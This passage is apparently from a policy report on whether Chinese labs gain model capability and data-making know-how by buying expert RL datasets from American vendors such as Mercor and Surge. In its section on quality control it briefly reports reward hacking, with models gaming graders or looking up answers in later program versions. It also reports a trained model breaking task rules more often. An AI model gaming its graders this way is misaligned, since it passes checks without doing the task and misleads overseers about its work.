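| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 35 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 13 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 5 |
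| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 4 |

Some of these tests are small, and SWE-Marathon's 20-point gain amounts to only four more tasks solved. Taken together, though, results this strong would have a probability below 0.001 if the training had no effect. The gains also hold on the tests released after Surge finished collecting its data (a probability of 0.004), so the experts couldn't have based their tasks on those tests. Two of the tests, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, come from Surge's competitors Scale AI and Datacurve, which had no reason to favor it.

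Training on 1,700 tasks greatly improved Kimi. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to finish its work, and that it mostly had the necessary knowledge beforehand. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it had typically passed 86% of the checks. It would build nearly all of a feature but leave out one requirement, or test only the cases it had thought of.

A second dataset might add less than the first if the first helps by teaching the model to finish its work, which it needs to learn only once. But Foody and colleagues found that scores in Mercor's January run rose in a nearly straight line as training went on, and they expected more data to keep helping. The February run did better with twice the data, but it also began from a newer model, so it doesn't show how much the extra data helped. For a lab that buys data every quarter, whether each new dataset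 keeps helping matters more than the size of any single gain, and nobody has published a good test of this.

### Weaknesses in the sellers' experiments

Vendors can publish only the experiments that worked, and neither Mercor nor Surge has said how many it left out. Mercor released the two trained models from its September run, along with the records of their test attempts, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the measurements. Repeating the training would require the 1,928 tasks, which Mercor sells.

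Another weakness of Mercor's results is that the training tasks and the test have the same makers and format. A model trained on one set of Mercor rubrics may learn what Mercor's experts like to see in an answer, and then score better on another set without becoming more useful to a law firm. The gains in a different harness and on Terminal-Bench suggest that this doesn't explain all of the improvement, but it could explain a good part of it. Consistent with this, Surge's gains were often smaller on outside tests than on its own tasks.

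The harness matters more than most of these papers let on. In November Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia on five Surge datasets, one at a time. They measured the original model themselves in every comparison and gave a margin of error for each gain. On twelve main tests the gains ran from 4.5 to 13.8 points. Then they changed the conditions, and several gains shrank or vanished:

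- Coding data raised Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 6.3 points in a harness used for training. In another harness, Terminus 2, the gain was 1.6 points, with a margin of error that ran from −2.2 to +5.4.
- The same coding data did nothing for SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, where the score slipped by half a point.
- On unseen coding tasks the model gained 8.6 points when it reasoned at the medium effort used in training, but only 2.4 at full effort.
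- Chart data was worth 11.2 points when the model could use its measuring tools and 0.2 points when it couldn't.

These results cast some doubt on the 14.6 points that Kimi gained on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which also ran in Terminus 2. Mehta and colleagues took the "before" score from an outside tester instead of measuring it themselves, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the rise. But the larger gain could well be real, because the Kimi data included 700 command-line tasks and the Nvidia model's coding data had none.

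Some of the data improved performance on unfamiliar work. Training on questions about PDF documents raised the Nvidia model's score by 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks across many programs, because the model became more likely to look up the figures it needed. It also broke a rule of the task more often, in 40.0% of cases after training compared with 34.7% before.

Low starting scores also make the gains look larger. A model that completes 4% of tasks has more easy failures to fix than a frontier model does. This is a strong objection to Mercor's January run but a weak one to the coding results, where the models started with higher scores. Kimi was already passing two-thirds of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the Nvidia model improved from 86.9% to 92.1% on a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, eliminating about 40% of its remaining failures.

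The most serious omission is that none of these experiments compares the expert tasks with an equal number of cheaper, ordinary ones. They therefore don't isolate what the expertise contributes, though expertise is what the vendors' customers are paying for. *SWE-Universe* (2026) and *CrossEnv* (2026) report that machine-generated tasks have also raised Qwen models' scores by around ten points on some tests. The effect premise still holds, because it requires only that the data improves the model.

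### Quality, quantity and rubrics

Research on data quality gives vendors some support. Ritchie and colleagues cite studies in which small, carefully chosen training sets matched or beat much larger ones, and others in which the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples per task. The vendors' datasets fit this pattern in size, with 363 to about 2,000 tasks each.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of how much a small rubric dataset can improve a model. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 requests, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The share of criteria it met on unseen requests rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost matching a model about 60 times larger that had not been trained on the dataset. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of instruction following.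 These figures probably overstate what a Chinese lab would gain on its flagship model, because a small model has more room to improve.

In the same paper, writers check the quality of each criterion before using it. They grade an answer by hand and check that the AI judge agrees, then edit the answer so that the verdict should flip and check that it does. One criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the writer had to specify the repetition of stressed opening consonants. A rubric with many such faults would train a model to satisfy the judge's mistaken readings, and adding more rubrics like it would make the problem worse.

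Independent tests of expert rubrics are rare. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, came from researchers at Scale AI, another vendor. The closest thing to a customer's evaluation comes from Meta. Mehta and Chen note that Surge's experts wrote the requests and rubrics for Meta's AdvancedIF test, and a Meta team also used expert-made rubrics as rewards in RL. Mehta and colleagues describe the resulting improvements as substantial in the Corecraft paper. Meta had little reason to exaggerate the value of a supplier's product, so its result is stronger evidence than another vendor's experiment would be. However, Meta is an American buyer with plenty of computing power.

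### Did purchases improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6?

All of this evidence comes from experiments. The only prominent claim that purchases improved a released Chinese model comes from SemiAnalysis. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel wrote that they believed access to Surge's environments had "played a huge part" in the improved abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

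They support this with one observation, that when labs advertise a model as better at making slides or spreadsheets, the improvement comes from additional RL. That is probably true, but a lab can do RL on tasks it made itself. Kourabi and Patel report in the same article that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, from which K2 Thinking was developed, describes a similar approach. Mehta and colleagues, in their October study of Kimi, cite it as an example of generating agent tasks on a large scale and combining them with RL. Moonshot could have bought environments as well, but its reported method is another possible explanation for the improvement.

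Test scores from the same period also make "a huge part" hard to accept for office work in general. The Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM 4.6 scored 4.0% and 3.8% on APEX-Agents. If they had already trained on a large amount of American office data, it had done little for their banking, consulting or legal work. GLM 4.6 also gained 11 points after training on 1,000 of Surge's customer-support tasks, so it still had a lot to learn from Surge's data, even though Surge was supposedly already supplying its maker.

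The claim is more believable for coding, or for narrower skills such as formatting a spreadsheet, which these tests barely cover. Kourabi and Patel also thought that most Chinese labs were only beginning to scale up RL. A lab in that position could get a large share of its early tasks from a single vendor, and the experiments suggest that even a thousand good tasks would make a noticeable difference. Purchases plausibly raised both models' scores on related work by a few points, but there is no public evidence that they did more.

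## What know-how a dataset carries and what stays with its maker

A finished dataset gives the buyer the results of its makers' know-how but only some of the know-how. A Chinese lab can train on a lawyer's rubrics without learning how the vendor found her, chose her questions or caught her mistakes. The argument that a sale transfers capability is therefore fairly strong for the buyer's model but much weaker for what its staff learn to do. A vendor that works with a lab for a year shows it far more about its methods than one that only sends a file.

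### Written-down and tacit know-how

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, an article on the philosophy of knowledge, that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Most people who can ride a bicycle can't say how they keep their balance, and some ride perfectly well with a wrong idea of how they do it. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but can't use that knowledge until they have practised applying it at the bedside. A teacher can point to examples, but the student has to work out what they have in common, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not put into words.

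MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They use "explicit knowledge" for information or instructions in words or symbols, which people can store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has fully written down, perhaps because nobody could. It passes from person to person, and anyone without a teacher has to re-create it by trial and error, which may take as long as it did the first time.

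The history of the atomic bomb shows how large the tacit part of know-how can be. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team tried to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people at the design centre but needed many times that number. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked on the American project. US officials say China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan then needed several years to master.

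These cases overstate the point somewhat. Much of the time went into producing plutonium or uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The documents also saved the Soviets some effort by letting them drop several approaches that the Americans had pursued in parallel.

Fuchs handed over instructions for building a bomb, whereas a data vendor hands over a finished product. Iraq's nuclear programme is a closer parallel. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it lacked skilled staff and still had no bomb by 1991. A Chinese lab that buys a dataset is better placed than Iraq was, because its staff already know how to train models. But like Iraq, it would lack the skilled staff it needed if it tried to make the next dataset itself.

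Some of what a vendor keeps is written down but not for sale, such as reviewer manuals, records of rejected tasks and the results of test runs. If a vendor sold these files, the buyer could have them in an afternoon, while tacit know-how would take months of working together to pass on. Vendors also publish some of this written material, as Mercor did with its training procedure.

### What a buyer gets with the files

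The buyer gets a good deal of the expert's subject knowledge, though most of it ends up in the model. The lawyer's rubric for the supply contract records that the deadline has passed and what the business should do next. It doesn't record why she checked the notice clause first or gave state reminder laws 5 points instead of 2. A model trained on several hundred of her questions may still pick up some of this, as Polanyi's pupil does, by finding what many examples have in common. The lab's engineers know no more contract law than before, so they would have to hire a lawyer to extend the rubrics to employment law.

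Choosing tasks that models fail is a separate skill, and the buyer gets only the finished selection. People in the business told Barber and Denain that this skill depends more on subject knowledge and prompting ability than on expertise in machine learning. One thought a very heavy user of AI tools could be better than an AI researcher at telling where models fail. Interviewees also wanted the tasks in a set to draw on shared skills and vary in difficulty, with some that the model never completes, some that it completes 5% of the time and some 30%, so that progress on the easier ones brings the harder ones within reach.

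A buyer can infer part of the maker's know-how by running its own model on the dataset. At 64 attempts per task, 2,000 tasks would take 128,000 attempts, about nine times as many as Surge used in its whole training run on Kimi. Eight attempts per task would sort the tasks roughly by difficulty with an eighth of the computing. But the buyer never sees the tasks that the vendor tried and threw out, which would show what looks hard to a person but is easy for a model.

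The buyer receives the finished rubrics. With 2,000 of them, a lab can study how experts break a good answer into points that a machine can check, and how heavily they penalise a dangerous error. A competent lawyer could then write more in the same style. PRBench already shows the format to anyone who wants it, so vendors have little left to protect here. But the buyer doesn't see the drafts. The writer who had to redefine alliteration for the AI judge learned to test the judge before trusting it. A lab that reads only the final criterion could copy the definition without learning to run that test.

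Know-how about quality control mostly stays with the vendor. The interviewees' most common concern was reward hacking, in which a model scores well by gaming the grader instead of doing the task. In some coding tasks, a model can find the answer by looking it up in later versions of the same program. A buyer may learn about this trick by noticing that its purchased environments leave out those versions. But the buyer receives only the final version of a grader, and one founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

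The rest of quality control is largely management. Someone has to keep hundreds of contractors motivated and make sure they don't submit a chatbot's work as their own. Tasks that no model ever completes also need checking, because they may be impossible. One founder had a second expert try to solve such tasks without seeing the answer. A buyer can't tell from the file whether anyone did this.

Even tasks that people have checked can be faulty. When OpenAI examined 138 tasks from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it found substantial problems in 59.4% of them, according to 硅星人Pro. OpenAI then stopped using the test.

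Checking data also takes computing power. Vendors use frontier models to generate material and to judge other models' attempts, and Dagher reports that Mercor spends more on tokens than on its employees. A Chinese lab that buys the finished tasks benefits from that spending without using its own chips, even if nobody at the lab learns anything.

A lab learns what data to order next from its own training runs, so this is the hardest part of its know-how to buy. A vendor's catalogue still offers some clues. If it lists three collections of spreadsheet tasks and none of poetry tasks, a buyer can guess that American labs have been paying for spreadsheet data.

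American labs treat their orders as sensitive. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, a blog post that draws on a Reuters report, says Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, because rival labs feared leaks about their strategy and technology. Barber and Denain also list secrecy about training priorities among the reasons labs build environments in-house. But a Chinese lab would still have to find its own model's weaknesses, because an American lab's old order describes those of an American model. Tencent's shopping list suggests the company already had firm ideas about what it needed.

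### A school that buys an exam

Suppose a school buys an excellent exam, with the answer key and marking guide, from an examiner who writes for the best schools in another country. The pupils practise on it until they pass. They are now better at the subject, and they stay better even if the examiner never writes to the school again. The next year, the school has several options:

- It can give the same exam to a new class. An AI lab is in this position whenever it starts again from a newly pretrained model, so a dataset can be useful more than once. But if each class arrives better prepared than the last, the exam eventually becomes too easy to teach them anything.
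- It can change the names and numbers in the old questions. This is cheap, but it mostly exercises skills that the pupils already have.
- Its teachers can write a new exam. They know what a good question and a good marking guide look like, but they don't know which new questions will catch the pupils out.
- It can buy another exam.

The third option is how the school would become independent. The teachers could write 200 questions, try them on the pupils, and keep the 40 that expose real gaps in their knowledge. Their first exam would probably be worse than the purchased one, but by the third or fourth they would have learned much of the examiner's job. Having bought an exam, they wouldn't need to invent the format, but they would still need to run the trials, which is how they would learn the tacit part of the skill.

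Regularly buying expert feedback data could speed up a foreign lab's progress now while leaving it more dependent on the vendor. Its models would improve for as long as the vendor kept selling, but its staff might never learn to produce such data themselves.

The lab may not face this choice for some time. After Mercor's September training run, the large Qwen model still failed nearly three-quarters of the office tasks it hadn't trained on when given one attempt at each. It would probably do better on the tasks it had trained on, but a dataset that difficult should still be useful for training the next model. Easier coding tasks would stop being useful sooner, since Kimi could complete many of them even before Surge trained it.

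### Three kinds of sale to the same lab

Surge offers both ready-made datasets and expert data made to order, according to AI Engineer's company profile *Surge AI*. Vendor staff could also sell advice. The table compares what one Chinese lab whose model is weak on contracts would get from each.

| Know-how | Off-the-shelf dataset | Made to order, over several rounds | Advice from vendor staff |
|---|---|---|---|
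| Expert's subject knowledge | yes, in the tasks and rubrics | yes, aimed at this model's weaknesses | little |
| Choice of tasks | a finished selection, made with other models in mind | some of the method, from seeing how the vendor responds to failures | some of the method |
| Rubrics | complete | complete, with reasons for some changes | general rules |
| Quality control | only the result | the result, plus what comes out when the two sides argue over faulty tasks | possibly much of the method |
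| What to order next | hints from the catalogue | practice at deciding | what American labs ordered and sent back |

A lab that buys an off-the-shelf dataset pays once and receives the files. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain. At those prices, 2,000 tasks would cost $400,000 to $4 million, a small purchase for a large lab. Buying the data may also shorten the time a lab spends testing training approaches, according to EconoTimes, which cites Forbes's reporting.

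A dataset that has already improved another model saves debugging work for a lab that is new to large-scale RL. If the lab writes 500 tasks, trains on them, and gets no improvement, the tasks could be bad, the grader broken, or the training software faulty, and it has to investigate all three. If it trains on 500 proven tasks instead, it can concentrate on its own software and settings. A lab that fixes such faults, as Mercor's team did before its September run, benefits in every later model, even if it never buys another dataset.

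This is the strongest argument that a dataset alone can permanently speed up a lab. The Soviets benefited in a similar way from knowing that the American design worked. But most of the benefit comes from the first good dataset, because a lab only has to get its training system working once. A trusted public dataset could serve the same purpose.

In a made-to-order project, the lab might first send the vendor 50 contract questions that its model got wrong. The vendor returns 300 tasks about deadlines and notice periods. After training, the model reads deadlines correctly but invents state laws, so the lab reports the problem and asks for more tasks. If each round takes a quarter, the lab gets four rounds a year. Data vendors' contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

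After a year, the lab's staff have watched the vendor turn four sets of failures into tasks, and they know which sets of tasks worked. They learn somewhat like apprentices, but they don't see the vendor choose between drafts or reject a contractor's work unless the two teams work closely together. Mercor's planned office in Asia could make that easier. The vendor also learns from these projects, including where Chinese models are weak.

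Advice could be worth the most per hour. A vendor employee who has served American labs might warn the Chinese lab that maths tasks are easy to produce but do less for a model's other abilities. A lab that heard this early could avoid months of work on the wrong data. This particular warning is already public, because a founder gave it to Barber and Denain and they published it. Hiring the employee would have much the same effect as paying for the advice.

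But although vendor staff know what the labs ordered, rejected and reordered, they may know little about how the labs trained on it. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers use an environment for RL and how much they use it to produce examples for a model to imitate. The press investigations haven't described any sale of advice to a Chinese lab. EconoTimes refers to "training services", which could include advice, but gives no example of it.

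The trade reporters have documented therefore falls mostly in the table's first two columns. If most of it is off-the-shelf data, the purchases improve the labs' models and perhaps help them fix their training systems, but the labs' staff learn little from them about making data. The premise that these sales transfer know-how would be considerably stronger if the labs were commissioning long custom projects.

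### Evidence that the know-how is hard to replicate

Dagher argues that a few vendors hold know-how that others can't easily replace, relying heavily on Barber and Denain's interviews. The essay quotes Barber and Denain as concluding that maintaining quality while scaling is the main bottleneck. The quoted words are actually one founder's, though Barber and Denain reach a similar conclusion themselves. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs described the same problem from the customer's side, saying it was hard to find people who could oversee the work. Customers have much less interest than vendors in making the vendors' job sound difficult.

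The interviews are good evidence that quality control is hard at large scale, but weak evidence about how long a newcomer would need to learn it. Scale matters because the experiments on Chinese models used no more than about 2,000 tasks each. At an assumed five hours per task, checking 2,000 tasks would take about 20 people three months. A large Chinese lab could find 20 people, but it is less clear whether they would catch the faults that an experienced reviewer catches.

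Prices offer some support for Dagher's view. Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale AI, and a former Scale employee confirmed that Surge often did better in customers' audits, as TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with 1b revenue* (2025) reports. Scale had every reason to copy whatever Surge was doing. If a large, well-funded competitor in the same country couldn't match the quality, some of the know-how was probably tacit, or at least well hidden. (Scale may also have chosen to compete on price.)

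Dagher also points out that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones, and takes this as a sign of how valuable it is to have data that others lack. Two founders independently gave Barber and Denain that figure. But it may only reflect the sales that the vendor gives up. If a vendor could sell a dataset at price P to one lab and then to k others, it loses nothing by selling exclusively at

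E = (1 + k) × P

A price of 4P to 5P therefore makes sense if the vendor expected three or four other buyers, which is about the number to expect in a market where roughly five companies do most of the spending. The vendor would ask for this price even if the data contained no unusual know-how.

A lab that agrees to pay this price must value keeping the dataset from competitors, or keeping its own plans secret, at a minimum of 3P to 4P. So some labs believe a rival would benefit from using the data, which supports the effect premise more than the transfer premise. Barber and Denain don't say how often labs make such deals. A lab that mainly wanted to protect the know-how behind the data would also have to stop the vendor from using what it learned on other projects, which exclusive rights to a set of files don't do by themselves.

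Dagher's remaining evidence is market concentration. Four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, according to "one industry count" whose source Dagher doesn't name. Dagher adds that switching away from these vendors is too costly for labs. A large market share could come from know-how that is hard to copy, but it could also come from having the money to hire thousands of experts quickly, or from customers who prefer a few established suppliers.

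Many labs switched away from Scale AI after Meta invested in it and hired its chief executive, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. These companies kept releasing better models. If Scale had held know-how that nobody else could supply, leaving it should have hurt them much more.

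### The case that vendors have no lasting advantage

The opposite view is that vendors mainly sell speed and staff. The Information, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, says they seem to lack a "long-term defensible moat", meaning an advantage competitors can't copy. Anthropic has tried many start-ups, and at some labs individual researchers sign their own contracts with vendors. Contracts are worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a new company can soon reach $10 million in annualised revenue. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, calls the vendors important but "not absolutely crucial".

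Some of Barber and Denain's evidence fits this view better than it fits Dagher's. One founder said the big vendors are valuable mainly because "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire people itself. Another founder had recently seen labs bring substantially more of the work in-house. A lab that can build its own environments doesn't depend on a vendor's secret methods, though it may still pay a vendor to save time.

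Mercor's gross margin also suggests that its customers pay mostly for labour. That margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, as 茄子 reports. A company with know-how that nobody could match would normally keep more. Mercor forecasts 46% next year and 56% by 2030, but it is raising money and so has an incentive to forecast high margins. Reaching those margins while competitors offer similar data would be evidence of an advantage that is hard to copy.

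The industry's youth is perhaps the strongest evidence on this side. Designers of nuclear weapons told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful. Nobody has five years' experience of building RL environments for language models, because the business took off only after OpenAI released o1 in late 2024. Mercor was founded in 2023 to make recruitment software. Within about three years it was one of the largest vendors, which suggests that a capable, well-funded company needs roughly three years at most to learn the work.

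However, Mercor had the leading American labs as customers, and they could tell it which tasks improved a frontier model and which were useless. ChinaTalk attributes Mercor's value to its ability to recruit excellent experts and build workflows that turn their complex work into useful training data. A new vendor can copy the recruitment fairly quickly, but the workflows improve through customer feedback, which a Chinese vendor would have to get mostly from Chinese labs.

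The evidence of switching is limited in a similar way, because American labs that left Scale could go to Surge, Mercor or another company that had experience with the same customers. Their switching shows that a lab can replace one American vendor with another, but it is much weaker evidence about a lab that has lost access to all of them. Dagher is probably wrong that any single vendor is hard to replace, but could still be right that American vendors as a group are. If so, losing access would hurt a Chinese lab most in quality control and in choosing new tasks, since it could keep using the datasets and rubrics it had already bought.

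## Whether the know-how moves with people anyway

People do carry know-how about expert data to Chinese labs, including some that no file contains. But few of those who know most about it are known to have moved, and at least one Chinese company that hired such a person has gone on buying data. So there is only some truth in the objection that stopping the sales would achieve little. The objection goes like this:

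1. The skill behind a good dataset is in people's heads.
2. Those people change employers and countries.
3. A Chinese lab can therefore hire the skill, whether or not it can buy the dataset.

Much of the skill in choosing and checking tasks is in people's heads, but how easily it moves depends on whether those people are freelance experts, lab researchers or vendor employees. The conclusion also depends on whether a new employee can replace a dataset. If the right employee makes a purchased dataset more useful, a lab will want both.

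### Freelance experts

The objection is strongest for the experts who write the tasks. The lawyer with the supply contract is a freelancer who works online, so she can finish a project for an American vendor on Friday and start on another platform on Monday. She doesn't need a visa, and if the second platform's customer is in Beijing, she may never find out. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard take this work to pay tuition or earn extra money. People with that motive will probably work for any platform that pays well.

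A data vendor can forbid a legal expert by contract to resell the tasks she wrote for it. She will still know how to write a rubric, and she knew contract law before she worked for the vendor.

Suppose a Chinese lab finds 250 such freelancers who will work ten hours a week, and each task takes ten hours to write. They would write 2,000 tasks in eight weeks. At $100 an hour, their work would cost $2 million, which is within the price range for a finished dataset of the same size. If expert labour were all that mattered, losing access to American datasets would delay the lab by about two months.

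But each of these freelancers knows only a small part of the work. The lawyer has seen her own tasks, and perhaps a reviewer's comments on them. She doesn't know which tasks the vendor threw out, or whether any model improved after training on hers. Finding the right people is also harder than it used to be. Mahapatra said a skilled Python programmer is no longer enough, because Mercor now has to see how a candidate would connect different tools inside a customer-management system. A lab that hires freelancers directly has to learn to do this screening itself.

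### Researchers who decide what to order

A researcher who has run post-training at a leading American lab knows what data the lab ordered, what it sent back to the vendor and what worked. Few people have this experience, and they are hard to count because the available studies track AI researchers in general.

Most Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-born researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, three were elsewhere and ten had left for China, a rate of less than 2% a year. Leaving is somewhat more common among the broader group of Chinese citizens with American science and engineering doctorates. More than 90%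 of those who graduated in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI.

A few returning researchers can still matter a lot. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. But the RL environment business started after that, so Yang can't have learned about it at Carnegie Mellon.

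Outsiders have studied DeepSeek's staff more closely than any other lab's. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of 201 of the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. Only 49 had ever held a research position in the United States, and most of those had stayed a year or less. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors, 271 of them with known affiliations. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had some American affiliation, and most of them are now in China.

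Both sides of the argument can use these numbers. DeepSeek built its models without many people from abroad, since most of its staff trained in China. But only ten of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers, a lower share than in the whole group, which suggests that foreign experience matters more among the company's core researchers than among the rest. The numbers don't show what those researchers learned abroad. A year at an American university counts as an American affiliation and teaches research methods, but the big orders for RL environments don't come from universities.

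Chinese researchers increasingly stay in China from the start. The largest recent count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). China employed 41% of them and the United States 34%, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. An earlier count, cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, put the American share for 2022 at 42%, so a difference of a few points means little. Nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were working in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

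This trend strengthens Chinese labs, but it weakens the objection that know-how moves with people anyway, because someone who has never worked at an American lab has no inside knowledge of one to bring home. The NeurIPS figures are also better evidence about academic research than about data, since the two biggest employers in the Carnegie count are Peking and Tsinghua universities.

### Recent moves between labs

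Yao Shunyu's recent move from OpenAI to Tencent fits the objection almost perfectly. Yao now runs Tencent's AI data department, along with other duties, and had argued that data would be the most important area of competition in the next stage of AI, according to 硅星人Pro. Someone in that job can tell a Chinese lab which data orders are worth placing, which is advice that datasets don't include.

Yet Tencent also drew up a request for training data, though it isn't known whether Yao was involved. 硅星人Pro lists Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies that bought more data from outside suppliers this year. Hiring someone who understands data evidently didn't remove Tencent's need to buy it, and may have made the company a better customer.

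Other researchers may not need to leave California. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan were expanding their offices there to hire from American rivals. US export controls on chips did not stop them. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, had 16 vacancies in San Francisco in June 2026. Some may be sales jobs, because MiniMax makes most of its money abroad.

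The pool of possible recruits is large. An Economist analysis found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These people might find it easy to move to a Chinese company, but the figure doesn't show that they want to.

Inside China, people move much more freely. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team, Seed, in the past year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent to strengthen areas including data engineering, according to Chinese press reports cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The article reports top pay of 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million. Tencent may therefore also be using anything ByteDance's staff learned from American vendors.

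### Travel limits, visas and contracts

Beijing treats its AI staff as a strategic asset and has made it harder for them to leave. In May 2026 Semafor reported limits on foreign travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, similar to those on nuclear scientists. Rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to "industrial or technological security" (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even a short trip. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relays that report and says that officials grew more worried after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

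These rules aim to keep know-how in China, but they could also indirectly slow the arrival of American know-how. A researcher in San Francisco considering a job in Hangzhou has to take into account that it may be hard to leave again. China has also struggled to attract foreign researchers, despite special visas and research grants, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). The people most likely to move are therefore Chinese citizens who want to go home anyway.

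The Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for each new H-1B visa, the usual work permit for skilled foreigners. The fee would push some Chinese graduates to return home sooner, but it would also keep others from ever joining an American lab, where they would learn the know-how that critics worry about.

Contracts limit the spread of know-how more than the movement of people. California, where most leading American labs are, doesn't enforce most clauses that forbid employees from joining a competitor. A departing researcher still can't lawfully take the old lab's data files or a list of what it bought. Courts have a much harder time protecting general judgment, such as a sense of which tasks waste money.

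### Vendor staff who change sides

Vendor employees know the most about quality control, and some also know what several labs have ordered. They often work closely with customers. 硅星人Pro reports that when Mercor builds a network of experts in a new field, its staff sometimes live at the customer's location. If a vendor employee joined a Chinese vendor, they would bring the tacit know-how that a purchased dataset lacks.

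No public report names an American vendor's employee who has done this. Most of the recorded moves are from labs to vendors. Mercor hired several leading researchers from OpenAI and other companies for its new research department. In China, Li Kuan, who had trained models and made training material for Alibaba's Qwen, founded the data company UniPat, and former MiniMax staff founded another, Copula Lab.

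The Chinese cases lend some support to the objection. Li learned the work from the customer's side, at a Chinese lab, and within a year UniPat was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $2.5 billion. That valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than the quality of UniPat's data, but Li's case suggests that a person can learn enough to start a vendor without having worked at an American one.

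### Why a new employee doesn't replace a dataset

Critics of the sales reasonably reply that one returning researcher doesn't bring thousands of graded tasks and couldn't recreate them quickly. At ten hours each, 2,000 tasks would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, and would require expertise in law, banking and medicine.

Buying a dataset can also be faster than hiring a researcher to build one. Suppose a lab recruits a researcher from an American competitor, and the offer, notice period and move take three months. The researcher spends a month finding out where the lab's model fails. Freelancers then write tasks for two months, and checking them takes one more. The lab can start training after seven months, compared with a few weeks if it had bought a dataset.

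These durations are guesses, but the pattern should hold. Buying gives a lab the biggest head start on its first dataset. Once the lab has the researcher and the freelancers in place, it can make the next dataset itself in about four months, and it can work on several at once. Purchases are therefore worth most to a lab that has not yet hired the right people, or has only just done so.

However, a dataset works "at once" only in a lab that knows how to use it. Mercor's team had to repair its software before the September training run could succeed, and a lab without experience of large-scale RL might waste good tasks for months. Such a lab could gain more from an experienced researcher than from another dataset, and the researcher would also make its existing datasets more useful.

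### A workforce trained at home

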